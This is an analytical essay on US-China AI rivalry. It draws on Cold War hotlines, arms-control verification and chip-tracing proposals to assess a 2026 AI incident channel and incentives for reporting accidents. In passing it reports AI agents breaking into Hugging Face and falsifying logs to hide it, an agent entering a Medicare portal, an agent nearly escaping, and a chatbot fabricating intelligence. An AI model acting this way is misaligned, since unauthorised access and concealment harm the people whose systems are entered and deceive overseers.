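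Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects American defences against distillation to slow the refinement of existing models in the near term, and American limits on renting chips to act later, mainly on the large training runs behind new flagships, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, adds that Moonshot and Alibaba depend on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers do. So far, pressure has delayed at least one Chinese model, and restraint is not known to have delayed any. It is still unclear which would work better in the long run, because a company delayed by a lack of chips will hurry as soon as it gets them.

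Chinese executives have generally not called for slower development either, Mint reports, citing Bloomberg. In the United States, by contrast, OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer of access for evaluators within days, and several leading companies later signed an agreement with Trump to police their own models. Altman had been discussing a slower pace with his staff for weeks before Amodei's essay, so Amodei may have influenced what OpenAI promised more than its decision to make a promise.

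### Which offers got an answer

What a rival would have lost by reciprocating is a better guide to how it responded than whether it could check that the other side kept its promise. Russia and China could easily have seen whether the United States kept its promise about satellites, but they refused to join it. Gorbachev could check very little of what Bush had promised, yet he reciprocated in eight days.

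| Offer | What a matching step would have cost the rival | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | A series of tests that it was about to begin | None until the United States had finished testing |
| Kennedy's pause, 1963 | Little, after a large series of its own | Matched, then made a treaty |
| Nixon on germ weapons, 1969 | New weapons that its scientists were promising | Matched on paper and broken in secret |
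| Bush's cuts, 1991 | Weapons that it feared losing control of | Largely matched |
| Satellite pledge, 2022 | A way to attack American satellites | Refused |
| Anthropic's measures, 2026 | A chance to catch up | None known from China |

Six famous cases are too few to prove a rule, and hindsight makes it easy to see what a government could safely give up. But the pattern makes sense, because in 1963 and 1991 the two sides could stop together without either ending up worse off, whereas a country that is behind in AI and copies a slowdown stays behind. Amodei said openly in his plan that it should.

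Anthropic also lacked the authority of the presidents who made the earlier offers. Kennedy and Bush could order their armed forces to do what they had promised, but Amodei could bind only his own company. Two days after his essay, Trump rejected the idea of slowing down at all, so even a Chinese leader who liked the proposal would have had no offer from the American government to respond to. By 5 December, Anthropic's delay had lasted only five days, which left little time for a response.

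Laboratories could more easily copy restraint that limits how they work without slowing them down. OpenAI, for example, decided to train frontier models without live internet access. A Chinese laboratory could do the same without falling behind, and its own networks would be safer. OpenAI made the change to protect itself and has not asked a Chinese company to match it.

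## What happened when rivals told each other more

A hotline and a set of rules for warships helped the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid fighting by accident, but both countries went on building nuclear weapons. Their record bears on the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, because people expect different things from openness between rivals:

- It might prevent a crisis. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, a quick explanation could persuade Beijing that it is not under attack.
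- It might correct a false belief about a rival's strength, as satellite photographs did for the missile gap.
- It might weaken the racing incentive, so that a laboratory that knows more about its rivals takes more time over safety.

When a country calls a rival to explain an accident, the call can prevent a crisis, but it does not make the country less eager to win. Success in preventing crises is therefore not evidence that openness slows a race.

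### Hotlines and warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took about half a day to receive and decode a long letter from Khrushchev offering a way out. The next year, the two governments set up a hotline, connected by teleprinter, to end such delays.

The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war. Washington used the line again during the 1973 war, according to an essay in War on the Rocks (2026). In 1987 the two governments agreed to add permanent centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to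 cyber crises.

The Soviet stock of nuclear warheads grew about tenfold between 1963 and 1986. The hotline did not cause this growth and was not designed to prevent it.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 addressed frequent dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, which used to shadow each other, cut across each other's bows and aim their guns at each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships two days in a row. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and gave crews signals for announcing what they were about to do. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss complaints in private.

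American officials spoke of more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s, and later counts were around 40. By then the Soviet navy was spending far more time at sea, so the risk at each encounter probably fell by more than the number of incidents did. If encounters doubled, for example, a drop from 100 incidents to 40 would mean each encounter was 80 per cent less likely to go wrong. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the decline, but the officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

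Both countries kept building warships, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration aimed for a navy of 600 ships. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, the vessels both navies most wanted to hide.

A warning also has to reach the people operating the radar. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the case from which he could order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the warning to the radar operators.

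### Notices that stopped

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries agreed to give each other 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops, so that an exercise would not look like the start of an invasion. Later agreements lowered the threshold and added inspections. Under the Vienna Document, which dates from 1990, governments also exchange data on their forces every year.

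These measures helped governments that wanted to reassure their neighbours. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded that month. In 2023 it announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the document. War on the Rocks points out that a breach of shared expectations can itself be an early warning. Russia's silence was such a warning, although American satellites had already shown the troops.

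### When openness may have slowed a race

The best example of openness slowing a rivalry is that of Argentina and Brazil. Under military rule, both worked on enriching uranium outside international inspection, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1983 Argentina told Brazil's president about its secret enrichment plant before announcing it to the world, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. The two presidents then visited each other's plants. In 1991 the countries founded a joint agency through which each inspects the other's sites, and neither built a bomb.

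Other conditions helped too. Military rule had ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the civilian presidents had little use for a bomb. The two countries' nuclear programs were also at a similar stage, so neither gave up much of a lead by letting the other see its work. In AI, by contrast, the United States has a lead that its president wants to keep, and China wants to catch up.

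### Inspectors and spies

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers a general explanation of why such agreements are unusual. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own country to attack, for example by showing where the weapons are or how few of them work. If catching cheating requires more access than the inspected country can safely allow, the two sides reach no agreement, even though both would like to spend less on weapons.

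As a hypothetical example, suppose a country would gain 10 by cheating and lose 20 if caught. Inspectors then need at least a one in three chance of catching it to deter cheating. Giving them enough access for that carries a 15 per cent risk of exposing secrets, which would do damage of 50. The expected loss is 7.5, so a country that gains only 5 from the agreement will refuse. If a new inspection method cuts the risk to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2.5 and the country can accept.

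Coe and Vaynman found evidence for their argument in the Cold War, in the arms competition of the interwar years and in Iraq after 1991. The Iraqi government complained for years that United Nations weapons inspectors were spying for the United States. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraqi security and intelligence buildings along with suspected weapons sites. The next month, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping.

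The argument applies to some promises about AI more than to others. Large data centres are visible from space, and companies announce many of them, so inspections would give a rival little new information for bombing them. The greater danger is that inspections would help a rival copy the technology. A missile's blueprint is of little use without a factory, but an inspector who learns how a laboratory trains its best model could remember the method and pass it on. An inspector who sees how a company isolates its agents also learns where to break in. Checking a limit on computing power would therefore expose much less than checking a promise about how carefully a laboratory handles its agents.

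The two sides would also have different things to hide. The leading country fears that its rival will copy its methods, while a country that is behind may not want its rival to see how far behind it is. Khrushchev disliked foreign inspection in general, and by 1960 he also had very few missiles to show.

AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes inspection even harder. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that inspecting such a technology is hardest when it is used throughout a country's army and economy, as AI increasingly is, because inspectors then have to look almost everywhere.

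### What anyone can check now

The most developed proposals check chips, because a company needs many thousands of them to train a frontier model. Yonadav Shavit set out one such system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a trace of the model on which the chip is working.
2. The developer keeps records of its training runs, which let an inspector confirm that a declared run produced those traces.
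3. Governments track the sale of chips, so that nobody can collect a large uncounted stock.

An inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of a country's chips took part in a secret run and each kept a trace, a random check of 300 chips would find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Shavit designed the system to keep models and data confidential, which would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. But somebody would have to build it into the chips and persuade each country that the other had not tampered with it.

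Checking where a chip is would be easier. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, counting the signal's trip there and back, can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed such checks in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), and by the end of 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software for them. The software can help catch smugglers, but it does not show what a chip is doing.

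Outsiders can now test published models, watch data centres from above and estimate where some chips are, but they cannot confirm that a laboratory has slowed its research, kept its agents off the internet or reported all its accidents. A laboratory could break a promise to do any of these things without starting a large new training run, so even Shavit's system would miss much of what the accusations of 2026 were about.

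### From Washington to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments have started with talks, which need no verification. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials supported the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, but that also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

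On 20 September Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent said the next day that he wanted both countries to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and criminal hackers. He also volunteered that the Hugging Face break-in was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management", as quoted in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Having said this about an American company, he is in a better position to ask China to be equally frank.

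Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American and Chinese governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). President Trump described the limits of this openness to reporters on 26 September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added that some people said it was two years.

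Trump's remark is compatible with the agreement, since a government can report an accident without revealing how its best model works. But the remark rules out most of the exchanges that might correct false beliefs about each side's strength. He also estimated a longer lead than the six to nine months others had given, and Beijing cannot tell whether he was boasting or knew about unreleased models.

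The heads of the two leading American laboratories wanted more. Speaking to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building systems to verify commitments, and then creating a global alert system. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Washington and Beijing have begun with the alert system, which is Amodei's last step and the least demanding of the three.

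In his New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to discuss tests before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On the same day, Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been technical talks on safeguards but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that a week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a serious incident or what should happen after an alert.

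The definition of an incident will decide what the channel is good for. VOA asked three specialists what it might cover. Paul Triolo suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to internet resources in either country, and Kyle Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI. Applied to the events of 2026, their descriptions give different results:

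| Event | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Australian Medicare portal | No, as it was in a third country | No | Yes |
| Criminals use Artex against banks and hospitals | Doubtful, as people chose the targets | Possibly | Yes |

Sending alerts quickly is also difficult. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. A company in that position may need days to find out what its agents did, and an alert sent before then could be wrong.

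The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that He and Bessent's teams would hold the next dialogue on 27 November. By 5 December there was no public record of an alert sent through the channel or of what the talks had produced. The two governments may have used the channel without announcing it. The breaches of American government systems that officials blamed on Chinese hackers would have been a poor first use of it, because governments do not give notice of their own spying.

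China has let other lines go unanswered. After a Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance plane in 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel that failed the same way would be useless in a crisis over Taiwan, when an unexplained break-in would be most likely to look like an attack.

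Practice at calmer times may help. In November 2026, Chinese and American military officers met in Washington to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai to review their rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. Those rules are the nearest Chinese-American counterpart to the 1972 agreement. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes both meetings.

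### A human in the decision

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use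 nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers many more decisions, which makes it more ambitious and much harder to define.

Inspectors cannot tell from a bomb crater whether a person or a program chose the target. In 2013 the researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including who authorised it, and deposit a digital fingerprint of that record with an outside body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the operation. After a disputed attack, the army would hand over only that attack's record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This would limit what a country has to reveal, but the record could not show whether the officer had considered the decision or merely pressed a button. Neither government has announced such a system.

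### The Chinese ship

Both the channel and the Shenzhen understanding could miss a mistake like one the Americans made during the war with Iran. In spring 2026, an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write this up as a standard report, which officers treated like any other.

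US forces were preparing to board the ship and already had aircraft in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation. One source said it "almost started a war". Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells the story from CNN, which relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the cargo was. A boarding might not have led to war, but it would have been a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers.

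People were involved at every stage. An analyst asked the questions, officers planned the operation and a commander would presumably have given the order. The plan therefore met the Shenzhen standard as Bessent described it, but people still nearly acted on something a chatbot had made up. To prevent such errors, an army has to label intelligence that AI helped to write and check it against the original material.

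An incident channel would have had limited use before the boarding. Asking Beijing about the cargo would have revealed that Washington was watching the ship, and perhaps how. Washington would also have had little reason to believe a denial, since a government smuggling nuclear parts would deny it too. The channel could have been more useful afterwards, when American officials could have explained that they had acted on a false report, much as Johnson explained the aircraft near the *Liberty*. That would require the governments to define an incident broadly enough to include bad advice from an AI system as well as break-ins by agents.

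### The price of candour

American companies' accident reports have become evidence against the United States, which gives Chinese laboratories little reason to publish their own. Chinese laboratories also have domestic reasons to keep quiet. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and have forbidden them to share unpublished flaws with most foreign organisations. Late that year, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

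This history supports Colville's suspicion that the Chinese government had a part in removing Z.ai's public list of software flaws. If the flaws were already public, as Z.ai said, removing the list didn't keep them secret. But it did hide how good Z.ai's model was at finding them, which the company or Beijing may have wanted to keep from American officials.

Punishing concealment can make candour pay, but the punishment has to be severe where secrets keep well. Suppose that a company loses R by reporting an accident. If it hides the accident and outsiders find out, which happens with probability p, it loses R plus a penalty K. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

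R ≤ p(R + K), or K ≥ R(1 − p)/p.

The penalty for hiding an accident has to be at least 1.5 times the loss from reporting it if outsiders discover 40 per cent of hidden accidents, and at least 24 times that loss if they discover only 4 per cent. Few governments would impose such a penalty on a company they regard as a national champion, so reducing the loss from reporting is more practical.

### Who receives the report

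Aviation shows how to make reporting mistakes less risky. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their near misses, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The next year NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names before sharing them. The FAA also waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar scheme for AI would protect a laboratory whose agent nearly escaped, but not one whose agent had broken into a health department.

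By this standard, the Chinese-American channel has the wrong people in charge. The two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, who leads for the United States, has threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and publicly blamed their models for attacks. A Chinese official who reported an accident to him would be giving him evidence against those developers. The trade relationship can also worsen quickly. On 30 November, American agencies warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, and Beijing accused them of "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

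Triolo suggested to VOA that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes could run the channel, and he thought the channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information well. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes export controls, so it is less independent than NASA was, but its staff would know what to ask about an escaped agent. The governments could promise not to quote a notice in public or use it as grounds for sanctions, and still be free to act on evidence they obtained elsewhere.

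Rivals could also agree in advance to limit what a notice has to contain. The Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a country to give notice of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross its borders. The notice must cover the time, place and nature of the accident and what other countries need to protect themselves. It does not have to include the reactor's design, and the convention does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

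A comparable notice about an AI agent would list the systems the agent had entered, when it entered them, whether it was still active and how to block it. The laboratory could keep the model's files and training methods secret. Washington could test whether such notices work by sending the first one about an accident that is already public, when being frank would do it almost no further harm.
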